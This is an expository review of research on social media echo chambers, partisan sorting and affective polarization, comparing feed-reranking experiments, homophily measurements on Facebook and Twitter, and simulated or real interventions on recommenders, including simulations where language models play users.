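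*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their For you feed without changing their ties to other users. A language model scored political posts on eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension moved posts that expressed at least four of them.

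In an earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), participants saw an unchanged feed for three days, then spent seven days either with an altered feed or in a control group. One treatment cut exposure to the hostile posts by 91%, and the other raised it by 23%.

| Treatment | Change in warmth towards the opposing party, from 0 to 100 | 95% confidence interval |
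|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | +2.1 | 0.2 to 4.1 |
| More hostile posts | −2.5 | −4.8 to −0.2 |

Piccardi and colleagues calculate that American partisans took roughly three years to cool towards each other by the same amount. Both intervals come close to zero, but the effects run in opposite directions, as expected, and surveys inside the feed gave similar results. The posts also made people angrier and sadder as they read, although these emotions had faded by the final survey. Nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasted, because participants completed that survey the day after the treatment ended.

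### Feelings change more easily than opinions

| Experiment | What changed | Duration | Issue opinions | Feelings about the opposing party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | Opposing politicians and commentators added | 1 month | Republicans moved away from them, Democrats did not clearly move | Not the focus |
| Levy | News outlets added | 2 months | No evidence of change | Less negative after news from the other side |
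| Nyhan and colleagues | Like-minded sources reduced by a third | 3 months | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Rathje and colleagues | Hyperpartisan influencers unfollowed | At least 6 months of follow-up | Not the focus | 23.5% better |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts reduced or increased | 7 days | Not the focus | About 2 points warmer or colder |

None of these experiments showed that like-minded sources make people's opinions on issues more alike, as the models assume. The shift among users of X's algorithmic feed comes closest, but the posts they saw and the accounts they followed changed at the same time.

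Feelings towards the other party changed in three of the four experiments that focused on them. The exception is the Facebook experiment, which also reduced uvicil posts but was probably too diluted to have an effect. In the X experiment, hostile posts made up 10.6% of the feed before the treatment, so cutting them by 91% removed almost a tenth of everything people saw. Piccardi and colleagues also excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political. Hostile posts from a person's own side may affect these feelings far more than like-minded posts in general.

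*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts Bail's result with Levy's and notes that Bail's experiment used opinion leaders, while Levy's used news outlets. A news report from the other side may be less irritating than a politician's attack. But the experiments also differed in platform and outcome, so comparing them can't prove that the source caused the different results.

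There is less evidence about knowledge. Showing people fewer like-minded posts on Facebook did not change their belief in false claims. People who unfollowed hyperpartisan influencers engaged with more accurate news, but they may not have learned anything from it. In *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) used a mobile app to hide political leaders' posts from people's X timelines, which made participants less susceptible to misinformation. As with hostility, who is posting seems to matter more than how many of a user's sources agree with each other.

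### Why the effects on opinions might be small

The treatments may have been too short. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations in three months would have gone undetected on Facebook, but if it kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 0.4 after two years. Nobody has shown that such effects add up, however, and they might level off or fade. Duration also can't explain everything, since a seven-day treatment on X changed people's feelings.

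Many of the attitudes measured in these studies were also long settled. By the autumn of 2020, most Americans had made up their minds about Donald Trump. In the experiment with X's feed, views on current events changed but party identification did not. People might be easier to influence on a new local question, such as a road charge, but none of the experiments tested this.

The participants had also chosen their friends and accounts long before the experiment, so much of any influence might already have taken place. If everyone Ines follows already shares her opinion and Facebook hides a third of their posts, the average of the rest still matches her opinion, so the bounded-confidence rule predicts no change. The null result on Facebook is therefore compatible with strong past influence. A better test would be to recruit new users of a platform and randomly vary how like-minded their first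 contacts are.

The simplest explanation is that like-minded posts have little influence on opinions. This would fit Levy's results, those from Facebook, and the finding that tastes rarely spread among the college students. But weak influence would not necessarily break the loop. When Sasahara and colleagues compared their model with Twitter data, simulated users moved only 1.5% of the way towards the average of the posts they agreed with at each step, and segregated camps still formed.

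Experiments on individuals can also miss collective effects. If only Ines sees a different feed, her friends keep posting as before, but if everyone's feed changed, they might also change what they post, and small effects could reinforce one another. The Facebook study could not detect such effects because its 23,377 participants were only about one in 10,000 of the platform's 231 million monthly users in the United States.

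### Törnberg's account: division through wider contact

In *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting*, Petter Törnberg (2022) uses a simulation to propose that social media divide people by connecting them beyond their local circle, rather than by placing them in echo chambers. In this account, the division comes mainly from partisan sorting, in which more and more opinions, tastes and identities line up with party.

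In a simplified example, many towns each have roughly equal numbers of party A and party B supporters. People talk mostly to their neighbours, so each town has settled on one view of a road charge, shared by supporters of both parties. Half the towns favour the charge, so knowing someone's party is almost no help in predicting their view of it.

Now suppose people hear from the whole country but listen mainly to their own party. By chance, 51% of party A's supporters and 49% of party B's favour the charge. If people adopt the more common view in their party, all of party A ends up for the charge and all of party B against it. Half the population still favours the charge, so division on the issue hasn't grown. But the division now follows party lines, and neighbours who vote differently no longer agree on the charge.

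In an interview in Hendrix (2022), *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, Törnberg explains why this matters for affective polarization. Two people who vote for different parties but support the same football team are sometimes on the same side, and such overlaps hold a society together. They disappear when even people's choice of car and football team matches their party. Törnberg adds that contact across party lines on social media is often hostile and strengthens each side's identity. A University of Amsterdam release quotes a comparison with the island in *Lord of the Flies*, where separate groups form and come into conflict.

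Törnberg gives the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront as a clear case of an echo chamber. Törnberg argues that although the evidence for echo chambers on the large platforms is weak, those platforms could still polarize people in another way.

The experiments fit parts of this account. On Facebook, a feed with fewer like-minded sources didn't reduce hostility, as we would expect if isolation isn't the cause. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2023) treats Bail's experiment as some support for Törnberg. Republicans who heard from the other side moved closer to the conservative position across a set of ten policy questions, which is consistent with sorting, but Democrats did not clearly move closer to the liberal one.

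Levy's result is harder to reconcile with Törnberg's theory, since news from the other side made people less hostile. Törnberg could reply that reading a news outlet isn't the kind of conflict the theory describes. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* presents another model, in which the effect of contact depends on how much people already trust the choices of their own side and distrust those of the other. When the distrust is stronger, consensus becomes impossible, and contact between the parties can deepen the division. This could explain why contact helps in one setting and harms in another, but neither Bail nor Levy measured the balance of trust and distrust in their experiments.

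The X experiment supports the idea that hostility drives affective polarization, but it doesn't show that contact with opponents is necessary. The treatment that increased hostile posts did so by adding posts that matched the participant's own politics. People can therefore come to dislike the other party more by reading angry posts from their own side, as one would expect in an echo chamber.

Local contact may also still matter a great deal. *Physical partisan proximity outweighs online ties in predicting US voting outcomes* reports that being physically near a party's supporters predicts voting better than online ties to them. This may count against Törnberg's theory, which requires wider contact to weaken the neighbourhood's influence. But a good predictor of votes need not be a cause of them, and the theory is more about hostility between parties than about voting.

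The two accounts are hard to separate because rewiring often changes both similarity and distance. If Ines replaces a neighbour who opposes the road charge with a party activist from another city who supports it, her network becomes more like-minded and less local. If she replaces him with another neighbour who supports the charge, her network becomes more like-minded but stays as local as before. None of the experiments compared these two kinds of swap, so the central claim of Törnberg's account remains untested.

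## How politically sorted online audiences are

If users keep dropping opponents and adding allies, their networks should end up sorted by politics, whether or not anyone changes their mind. Estimates of the share of a user's contacts who share the user's politics range from about half to nine in ten. Much of this variation arises because researchers count different ties and users.

### Friends and news on Facebook

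Bakshy, Adamic and Messing (2015), in *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook*, studied American users who called themselves liberal or conservative in their profiles. On average, 23% of these users' friends stated the opposing ideology. This figure must leave out friends who stated no ideology, because only 9% of American users stated one. The share of friends with the opposing ideology was below 9% for a quarter of the users studied and above 33% for another quarter.

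The journal version, *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, covers 10.1 million users. The researchers classified more than 226,000 news articles by the politics of the people who shared them, then worked out how many of the articles at each stage came from the other side:

| Articles | Share from the other side, for liberals | Share from the other side, for conservatives |
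|---|---|---|
| Shared by random users | 45% | 40% |
| Shared by friends | 23% | 34% |
| Seen in the feed | 22% | 33% |
| Clicked on | 20% | 29% |

Getting news from friends instead of random users reduced the share of opposing news for liberals by 22 percentage points. The feed algorithm reduced it by one more point, and their own clicks by about two. For conservatives, getting news from friends reduced the share by only six points, so their friendships exposed them to much more opposing news than liberals' friendships did.

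Bakshy and colleagues concluded that people's networks mattered most and feed ranking much less. But Facebook also suggests friends, so those suggestions could explain part of the drop between random users and friends. Messing later conceded in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023) that the original paper had ignored this.

### Why articles look more divided than websites

González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, repeated the analysis for the 2020 election with 208 million American users. They found high ideological segregation, which was greater in the news people saw than in the news they could have seen, and greatest in the news they engaged with.

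Measures of audience segregation depend heavily on whether one compares websites or single articles. Suppose a news site publishes two articles. One reaches 90 conservatives and 10 liberals, and the other reaches 10 conservatives and 90 liberals. The site's overall audience is evenly split, but the average conservative reads an article whose audience is 82% conservative, and the average liberal reads one whose audience is 18% conservative. The usual index of news segregation subtracts the second figure from the first, so it gives 0 for the site and 0.64 for the articles. Site-level figures hide this segregation, and the problem is worse for sites such as YouTube and Reddit, which carry material from every side.

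Whether segregation is measured by website or by article also affects how much of it one attributes to the algorithm. *Science* printed Messing's objection and a reply from González-Bailón and Lazer as *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023). News was more segregated by website after Facebook had ranked it than before, but Messing pointed out that ranking made no meaningful difference overall when segregation was measured by article. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that this average combines opposite effects, because ranking increased segregation in articles shared by friends and pages but reduced it in articles shared in groups. They also found that ranking enlarged a uniform cluster of audiences on the right by either measure.

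Articles are a better unit than websites for measuring segregation, because a website's average can hide two separate audiences. Messing is therefore right that ranking had little effect on total segregation. But the algorithm did add some segregation for friends and followed pages, which are the ties that rewiring changes. Both sides agree that the figures leave out any influence of Facebook's suggestions on who became friends.

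### Most Twitter users follow no politicians

Counting only political accounts makes Twitter look far more divided. Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter*, tracked a random sample of 1,437,774 users from 2016 to 2019 and checked whether they followed any of 2,624 national politicians, pundits and news organizations. About 60% followed none, not even Donald Trump or Fox News, while 71% followed at least one of 1,000 celebrities.

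The researchers could estimate an ideology for only 180,203 users, or 13% of the sample. After they set aside the moderates, about 90% of the political accounts that the remaining users followed were on the user's own side. Retweets were more one-sided still:

| What Wojcieszak and colleagues counted | Own side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Political accounts followed | about 90% | about 10% |
| Posts from these accounts shared | 93% | 7% |
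| The same, without negative comments on the other side's posts | 93% | 5% |

Users often shared an opponent's post to attack it. They added a comment to about a third of the opposing posts they shared, but to less than a tenth of those from their own side, and 63% of their comments on opposing posts were negative. A retweet network in which every share counts as agreement therefore includes some hostile shares.

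The 90% figure exaggerates how closed these networks are because it leaves out moderate users and moderate accounts. Moderates made up about 35% of the political accounts that liberals followed and about 20% of those that conservatives followed. With these included, roughly 58% of liberals' political follows and 71% of conservatives' were on their own side. In both groups, fewer than one in ten were on the opposing side.

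The method also produces some of the one-sidedness. It infers users' ideology from the political accounts they follow, then tests whether they follow accounts that match that ideology. Someone who follows as many conservatives as liberals is likely to count as a moderate and be excluded from the comparison. Wojcieszak and colleagues repeated the analysis with moderates assigned to one side or the other and found a weaker version of the same pattern.

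Liberals and conservatives had nearly identical percentages, but the conservatives' figure implies stronger selection. About 71% of the accounts classified as liberal or conservative were liberal, so a liberal who followed them at random would reach 71% agreement, and a conservative only 29%. Rescaling the observed percentages in the same way as the homophily index gives about 0.6 for liberals and about 0.8 for conservatives. This calculation is rough because it weights all accounts equally, however prominent they are.

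### Online follows and offline neighbours

One way to judge whether 60% or 90% agreement is high is to compare people's online ties with the places where they live. Brown, Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation*, matched about 950,000 Twitter users to American voter records by name and location. For each person, they calculated the share of co-partisans among the 1,000 nearest voters and among the Twitter accounts the person followed.

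The researchers took voters' party from registration records or, where a state had none, from a statistical estimate. This avoids the circularity in the work on political elites. They still had to infer the politics of the followed accounts from the politicians those accounts followed, which excludes accounts that follow hardly any politicians.

| Share of co-partisans | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile |
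|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, neighbours | 42% | 55% | 71% | 86% | 93% |
| Democrats, accounts followed | 36% | 52% | 66% | 78% | 86% |
| Republicans, neighbours | 31% | 44% | 57% | 68% | 77% |
| Republicans, accounts followed | 20% | 33% | 51% | 72% | 88% |

The median user in each party had a slightly more mixed network on Twitter than in their neighbourhood. Democrats' Twitter networks were more mixed at every point in the table. Republicans varied more online than offline. The quarter of Republicans most isolated on Twitter had a larger share of co-partisans there than the quarter most isolated offline had among neighbours. The least isolated quarter on Twitter had a smaller share than the least isolated quarter offline. Republicans over 60 were more segregated on Twitter than in their neighbourhoods.

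Republicans in the most densely populated areas and Democrats in the most sparsely populated ones had more co-partisans on Twitter than among their neighbours, who mostly supported the other party. In general, though, people with more co-partisan neighbours also followed more co-partisans, and this held within each party.

A gap of five or six points is small enough that details of the method matter. Brown and colleagues call a followed account nonpartisan if its score falls in a narrow band between the parties. Their formula appears to count these accounts in the total, which lowers the online share of co-partisans. If about 7% of the accounts fell in the band, leaving them out would raise the Democrats' online median from 66% to 71%, the same as offline. For Republicans, closing the gap would take about 10%.

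Neighbours are also an imperfect stand-in for offline contacts. In a survey of 2,270 people, those who reported more co-partisan neighbours also reported more co-partisan friends and colleagues, but friendships could still be more or less segregated than neighbourhoods. And people can live near somebody without hearing their views on immigration, whereas those who followed somebody on Twitter were likely to see such views eventually.

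*Physical partisan proximity outweighs online ties in predicting US voting outcomes*, by Tonin, Lepri and Tizzoni, reaches a similar conclusion with different data. It compares Facebook friendships between US counties with records of how often people from those counties were in the same place. In metropolitan areas, segregation was higher offline than online. In the median county, a Facebook friendship with someone outside the county was 1.19 times as likely as one with someone inside it, while being in the same place as someone from outside was only 0.27 times as likely as being in the same place as another resident. This supports Törnberg's premise that online ties reach further than local ones.

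However, county averages can hide people's selection of friends who share their politics. If a Democrat in Chicago has ten friends in a rural county that votes 80% Republican, the method treats eight of them as Republicans, even if all ten are Democrats who moved there for work.

### The range of opinions people follow

The bounded-confidence models depend on how far apart two people's opinions are, and party labels are a poor guide to that distance. In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) scored each user's opinion from 0 to 1 and measured how far it was from the opinions of the people they followed or replied to. They used replies in a Reddit politics forum over 24 months, replies to Italian tweets about COVID-19 vaccination, and follows among Twitter users who discussed six contentious American topics.

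Users' contacts spanned a narrower range of opinion than randomly chosen contacts would have. Luan and colleagues then ran a stricter test, drawing random replacements only from a band of opinion as wide as the user's real range. On Reddit, 55% to 58% of users were closer in opinion, on average, to their real contacts than to the replacements, compared with a benchmark of 50%. In the Twitter follow networks, the share generally exceeded 60%. When the test used the distance to the most distant contact instead of the average distance, the shares were 56% to 60% on Reddit and generally over 70% in the follow networks.

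Luan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the type of tie, since people often reply to argue but usually follow those they agree with. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in topic and in how the researchers estimated opinions. For the follow networks, they used the political slant of the links users shared, and opinions there had split into two camps. For Reddit, they used the wording of posts. A fair test would compare follows and replies among the same users.

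The range of opinions someone follows also doesn't reveal their tolerance for differing views, since a recommender may not have suggested anyone with more distant views. Luan and colleagues acknowledge this and make no claim about how opinions change. They note that an earlier analysis of the Reddit data looked for the gradual convergence that bounded-confidence models assume and found only limited support for it.

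### Has sorting increased over time?

If the feedback loop is strong, homophily should rise as users keep replacing ties. Garimella and Weber (2017), in *A Long-Term Analysis of Polarization on Twitter*, looked for this trend between 2009 and 2016. They collected the followers of well-known American politicians and news outlets and estimated when each follow began. They also analysed the tweets of 679,000 users who had retweeted a politician. Follows, retweets and hashtags all became 10% to 20% more one-sided in relative terms.

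Part of this increase could come from the measure. To avoid reading too much into a single follow, Garimella and Weber started each user with one imaginary follow on either side. Someone who follows k accounts, all on the same side, then gets a score of

k/(k + 2)

on a scale from 0 (balanced) to 1 (completely one-sided). With four accounts the score is 0.67, and with six it is 0.75. The user was entirely one-sided from the beginning, yet the score has risen by about 12%. If users followed or retweeted more political accounts in later years, the trend would appear even if their habits had not changed. The paper doesn't report whether they did.

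An opposite bias could make the measured increase too small, because the researchers could see only follows that still existed when they collected the data. If people drop opponents sooner than allies, many opposing follows from 2009 would have disappeared by then, and the early networks would look more one-sided than they were.

*The Ebb and Flow of Controversial Debates on Social Media* (2017) analyzed five years of retweet networks around four controversial topics and found no long-term increase in division. The debates became more divided when an event drew attention to them, but only temporarily. Division in hashtag use in Garimella and Weber's data similarly peaked around most elections. The two studies' results are compatible, because users could become more one-sided overall while the debate on a given topic remained as divided as before.

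Changes in individual ties are more direct evidence. Garimella and Weber cite work by Du and Gregory, who compared two snapshots of a sample of Twitter's follow network. New follows were at least three to four times as likely to form within existing communities as between them, and follows between communities were more likely to disappear. This pattern matches the rewiring in the models, but Du and Gregory identified communities by their ties, not by opinion, so triadic closure within communities unrelated to politics would produce the same result.

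The news that liberals and conservatives engaged with on Facebook grew further apart between 2017 and 2020, according to *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues, 2024), a study of 6.3 million links from 1,231 popular news sites. The gap widened in two shifts, and the researchers connect both to major updates of Facebook's feed algorithm. Engagement with news rose in the first shift and fell in the second.

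A change that coincides with an algorithm update is weak evidence for a loop driven by users' choice of friends. The data also don't show how many different people were active. If moderate liberals and conservatives had stopped clicking on news, the gap would have widened even if everyone else's reading had stayed the same.

Comparing the Facebook studies from 2015 and 2023, Messing observes that liberals seemed to see far more opposing news in 2020 than in the earlier data, while conservatives saw less. A feedback loop that works the same way for everybody would not produce opposite trends, though the two studies also covered different groups of people.

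Even a flat trend wouldn't rule out the loop, because a platform's average includes new users, who haven't had time to sort their ties and could offset growing homophily among long-standing users. To test for this, researchers would have to follow the same accounts from the day they joined.

Brown, Cantoni and colleagues (2025), in *Sources and Extent of Rising Partisan Segregation in the U.S.*, use data on 143 million voters to show that neighbourhoods are also becoming more politically segregated. An increase in segregation online may therefore partly reflect changes in who users know offline.

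### Leaving for another platform

Users can also sort themselves by changing platforms, for example from X to Bluesky or to Truth Social, the network owned by Donald Trump's media company. Someone who leaves a platform cuts all their ties there at once and then chooses ties from a different population.

Anyone who studies only the old platform may barely notice such a move. Suppose the platform has 600 left-wing and 600 right-wing users, and each follows ten accounts, seven of them from their own side, which gives a segregation index of 0.40. Half the left-wing users then leave for a new platform, where they follow only one another, and the users who stay don't replace the accounts that have gone.

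| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Own-side share, right-wing users | 70% | 82% |
| Own-side share, left-wing users who stay | 70% | 54% |
| Segregation index, old platform | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Segregation index, both platforms together | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The right-wing users' networks have become more uniform and those of the remaining left-wing users more mixed, even though nobody who stayed has unfollowed anyone. The old platform's index has hardly changed, because its smaller left-wing population also lowers the number of cross-group ties expected by chance. Most of the new segregation is between the platforms.

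The example assumes that people who leave stop seeing posts from the other side, but those who keep both accounts can still see them. People who leave may also have read little politics before.

The measurements from Facebook, Twitter and Reddit each cover a single platform, so they would miss sorting of this kind. They are also of little use for describing X today. Brown and colleagues give conflicting dates for their Twitter data, ranging from 2021 to February 2023, and the platform changed owners in October 2022. Democrats made up 47% of the users Brown and colleagues matched and 46% of the X users in Gauthier and colleagues' feed experiment in the summer of 2023. The researchers recruited these samples in different ways, but the similar figures give no sign that Democrats had left in large numbers by then. Both samples predate Bluesky's opening to the general public in 2024.

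### Are echo chambers overstated?

Researchers who think the problem is overstated point to the mixed networks of typical users, and to television. University of Pennsylvania researchers report in *Don't be too quick to blame social media for America's polarization* that American television news audiences are more segregated than online ones and more likely to remain so. After six months, left-leaning television audiences were ten times as likely as their online counterparts to still have a segregated news diet, and right-leaning television audiences were 4.5 times as likely. Even so, 70% to 80% of these viewers had changed their diet by then, and the researchers estimate that about 4% of the population is in a lasting echo chamber.

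Researchers who take echo chambers more seriously cite the 90% agreement among followers of political accounts and the uniform audiences on the right of Facebook, but they study more politically engaged people. *Filter Bubbles, Echo Chambers, and Online News*, for example, deliberately covers 50,000 active readers of online news, who tend to be more politically active and to prefer partisan media. Politically engaged users are a conspicuous minority. The 13% of users whose ideology Wojcieszak and colleagues could estimate made 86% of all shares of posts from political accounts.

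Much of the disagreement therefore comes from which users are counted. In the same dataset, the typical Twitter user followed no national political accounts, and so had no political echo chamber, at least among the accounts they chose to follow. But the typical user with a clear ideology followed political accounts almost entirely from one side or the centre.

The cut-off matters just as much. If an echo chamber is a network with at least 80% co-partisans, the percentiles that Brown and colleagues report imply that between 10% and 25% of users in each party had one on Twitter. More than a quarter of Democrats but fewer than 10% of Republicans lived in a neighbourhood that met the same cut-off. So echo chambers were more common online than offline for Republicans, although the median Republican had a more mixed network online. *Offline partisan segregation exceeds online echo chambers in the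 United States*, a newer version of the paper, is correct about the typical voter in both parties, but its title doesn't hold for Republicans under this definition.

Most of these studies also count people or sources by party or ideology, which measures segregation but not agreement on issues. A Democrat who follows only Democrats may see them argue every day about a road charge. That network would not be an echo chamber on road charges by the definition used here, so the share of users in an echo chamber on a given issue could be well below the party-based figures.

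## Ways to weaken the feedback and how they have been tested

A platform could try to weaken the feedback loop when users drop a tie, add one, or read their feed. Most of the evidence comes from simulations. The experiments on real users mostly changed what people saw rather than whom they followed.

### When a user is about to drop a tie

Suppose Ines snoozes the account at −0.5 for 30 days instead of unfollowing it. For that month, her feed looks the same as if she had unfollowed it, but then the account comes back, and she hasn't replaced it with one closer to her own view. Under bounded confidence this helps little, because the returning posts are still too far from her opinion to influence her.

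Snoozing could matter more in the two-opinion voter model, where any contact can persuade. With four ties per person, the network in that model breaks in two when people respond to more than about 38% of disagreements by rewiring. Suppose people rewire in half of disagreements and copy the contact's opinion in the other half. If half the rewirings became snoozes, which change neither ties nor opinions, rewiring would make up only a third of the remaining changes (0.25 out of 0.75), and the network would stay in one piece.

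In practice, snoozing would mostly protect ties that have little to do with politics, since the Koreans whom Kwak and colleagues interviewed rarely unfollowed anyone over opposing political views. Muting on X might also narrow later suggestions, as unfollowing can.

A platform could also warn users who are about to drop their last source of some view. Ines would get no warning when she unfollowed the account at −0.5, because the one at −0.25 also opposes the road charge. She would get a warning if she then unfollowed the account at −0.25. In the model by Jang and colleagues, two camps stay in contact if enough ties are permanent. In a random network where each person has k ties, the share of ties that must be permanent is about 1/(k − 1), or only about one in 199 when each person has 200 ties.

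However, people in that model always adopt the opinion of a permanent contact they disagree with, while Ines could heed the warning and then scroll past the posts. The warning might also lead people to keep following the wrong accounts. In the experiment by Rathje and colleagues, people felt better about the opposing party after they unfollowed hyperpartisan influencers. If someone's last source on the other side is such an influencer, continuing to follow them could do more harm than good.

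### Suggesting less similar accounts

The mixed recommender that Dantas Franco and colleagues simulated moderated opinions most when it favoured shared contacts only weakly, with an exponent below 0.4. At 0.4, a candidate with 16 shared contacts is only about three times as likely to be recommended as a candidate with one.

Dantas Franco and colleagues argue that users would be unlikely to adopt a recommender that suggests people at random. But their simulated users accept every suggestion, so the model can't show how dissimilar a suggested person can be before users refuse.

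In the second Twitter experiment by Martel and colleagues, real users followed back a bot from the other party about a quarter as often as one from their own. Opposing news outlets made people less negative about the other party in Levy's experiment, whereas opposing politicians and commentators pushed Republicans further away in Bail's. Recommending opposing news outlets might therefore work better than recommending opposing politicians.

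### Relevance against conflict

Wang and Kleinberg (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations*, ask whether the suggestions people are most likely to accept are also the ones that reduce conflict most. They use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which everyone has an initial opinion that never changes and an expressed opinion that depends on their contacts:

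expressed opinion = (initial opinion + sum of contacts' expressed opinions) / (1 + number of contacts)

Polarization in this model is the sum of everyone's squared distance from the average expressed opinion. Disagreement is the sum of the squared differences between connected people's opinions, so it is low when opinion homogeneity is high. Conflict is polarization plus disagreement.

Pia and Omar are two invented people with initial opinions of 1 and −1 and no other contacts. If they connect, Pia's opinion settles at 1/3, halfway between her initial opinion and Omar's expressed opinion of −1/3.

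| | Without a tie | With a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed opinions | 1 and −1 | 1/3 and −1/3 |
| Polarization | 2 | 0.22 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0.44 |
| Conflict | 2 | 0.67 |

Wang and Kleinberg prove that adding a tie never increases conflict in this model. Disagreement can rise, as it does here, but polarization then falls by at least as much. The tie lowers conflict by

(difference between expressed opinions)² / (1 + network distance)

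The network distance between two people with no contacts is 2, so a tie between Pia and Omar lowers conflict by 4/3. For two people with exactly the same four contacts, the distance is 0.4. A tie between people whose expressed opinions differ by 1 lowers conflict by 0.71 if they share those four contacts and by 0.33 if they have no contacts. The most effective ties therefore join people who are close in the network but far apart in opinion, an unusual combination.

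The theorem covers adding ties, but rewiring also removes them. Because removing a tie reverses adding one, the theorem also implies that removing a tie never lowers conflict. If Ines drops someone who disagrees with her and then adds someone who expresses exactly her own opinion, conflict rises, because dropping the first tie raises it and adding the second doesn't change it.

A recommender often has to choose ties without knowing which topic people will argue about next. On average over many topics, the ties that reduce conflict most join people from different clusters who are still fairly well connected to each other. Wang and Kleinberg illustrate this with two large clusters linked by two small bridging groups. Ties within a cluster reduced conflict least. Ties between the clusters reduced it most when both people had contacts in the better-connected bridging group. Such pairs may well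 be friends of friends, whom ordinary recommenders also favour, so choosing ties to reduce conflict partly overlaps with ordinary recommendation.

### Would users accept the suggestions?

Wang and Kleinberg tested 13 recommendation methods on samples of the Reddit and Twitter networks to see how far the goals coincide in practice. They removed 100 real ties and mixed them with up to ten times as many pairs of unconnected people. Each method chose from all these pairs, but the researchers added only the real ties it chose to the network. They then compared the resulting drop in conflict with the largest possible drop.

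On Reddit, one neural network achieved up to 95% of the possible reduction in conflict, while a method that ranks pairs by the overlap in their contacts mostly achieved less than 20%. Some, but not all, of the more accurate methods also reduced conflict more. A method designed only to minimize conflict found so few real ties that Wang and Kleinberg call it barely usable as a recommender. It found the fewest of any method, but it usually reduced conflict the most because those few ties were so effective.

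This test treats every existing tie as acceptable and every other pair as unacceptable. Users weren't asked, and they might welcome an account they had never come across. The follow-back rates from Twitter allow a rough calculation. If people accept an opponent about a quarter as often as an ally, a tie to an opponent has to reduce conflict four times as much as a tie to an ally to be equally worth suggesting. The reduction grows with the square of the difference in opinion, so the opponent's opinion only has to be twice as far from the user's as the ally's is. By this formula, a recommender should keep suggesting opponents even if users turn most of them down.

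But the formula assumes that every accepted contact pulls a person's opinion closer. Under bounded confidence, a tie between two people whose opinions are too far apart changes neither person's opinion and only adds disagreement. Wang and Kleinberg chose their model partly because a long series of experiments on people has confirmed its predictions, but the Republicans in Bail's study don't fit it.

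Even in the model, reducing conflict increases unhappiness, which Wang and Kleinberg define as disagreement with contacts plus the squared distance between each person's initial and expressed opinions. They prove that conflict and unhappiness add up to the same total in any network. Pia and Omar's total is 2. Before they connect, it consists entirely of conflict. Afterwards, 1.33 of it is unhappiness, because both now disagree with a contact and express opinions that differ from their initial ones. Wang and Kleinberg leave this paradox unresolved. It depends on the assumption that people suffer when they express a view other than their first one, but someone whom a friend has persuaded may not suffer.

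### Language models as simulated users

Adding ties had the opposite effect in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, which simulated 100 users with about 250 ties between them. Language models wrote the posts and decided whether to change their stance after reading one. The main topic was remote work. In some runs the researchers added 200 recommended ties, and in others they showed each post to four extra users without changing any ties.

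Every kind of recommendation increased polarization, measured as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. The variance was 0.64 without recommendations and between 0.05 and 0.12 higher with them. To equalize the number of posts seen, the researchers stopped the runs with recommendations early, after 113 steps on average instead of 200. This reduced the largest increase in polarization from 0.12 to 0.08 and the smallest from 0.05 to about 0.04. The average distance from a neutral opinion had risen by 0.10 to 0.12 with recommendations, and stopping early removed about half of that increase.

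These networks gained 80% more ties, so the experiment says little about rewiring, which keeps the number about the same. It also conflicts with Wang and Kleinberg's theorem only because the simulated users follow a different rule. They don't average the opinions they hear, and they often become more extreme when averaging would make them more moderate:

| Language model | More extreme after a milder post from their own side | Further towards their own side after an opposing post |
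|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 40% |

The table doesn't show whether people react like this, and the results differ between the three models. Two of the models also had a slight built-in drift, DeepSeek towards one side of the issue and GPT-4.1-mini towards the other. A researcher who used only one model could mistake this drift for an effect of the recommender. The simulated users also had no memory of earlier posts, accepted every new tie and read everything they received, so the simulations can't show whether a person would accept a suggestion or unfollow the account a week later.

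Language models can respond to wording, which numerical models leave out. When the researchers added a dismissive sentence to a post, the share of opposing readers who moved towards its author fell from 53% to 27%. This is a specific prediction that researchers can test on people. It also suggests that a recommender that uses only an account's position could miss what makes contact with opponents succeed or fail.

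In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) compared remedies on a simulated platform where language models played users who could post, repost and follow each other. Echo chambers formed, a small elite received most of the attention, and the platform amplified the more partisan voices. Larooij and Törnberg tried six interventions, including chronological feeds and an algorithm that favours posts with appeal across party lines. The improvements were modest, and some outcomes got worse. A chronological feed, for example, spread attention more evenly but amplified extreme content. The size of each effect depends on how closely the language models imitate people.

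### Fewer reposts and chronological feeds

Reposts could either divide or reunite the simulated populations of Zhao and colleagues, so a platform that limited them might help or harm.

In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) removed all reposts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, and ended up knowing less about the news. Their political attitudes did not change measurably.

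In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), the same team replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but polarization did not change significantly. The drop in use fits the repeated claim by Meta and other companies, reported in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026), that users say they prefer a feed without an algorithm but engage less when they get one.

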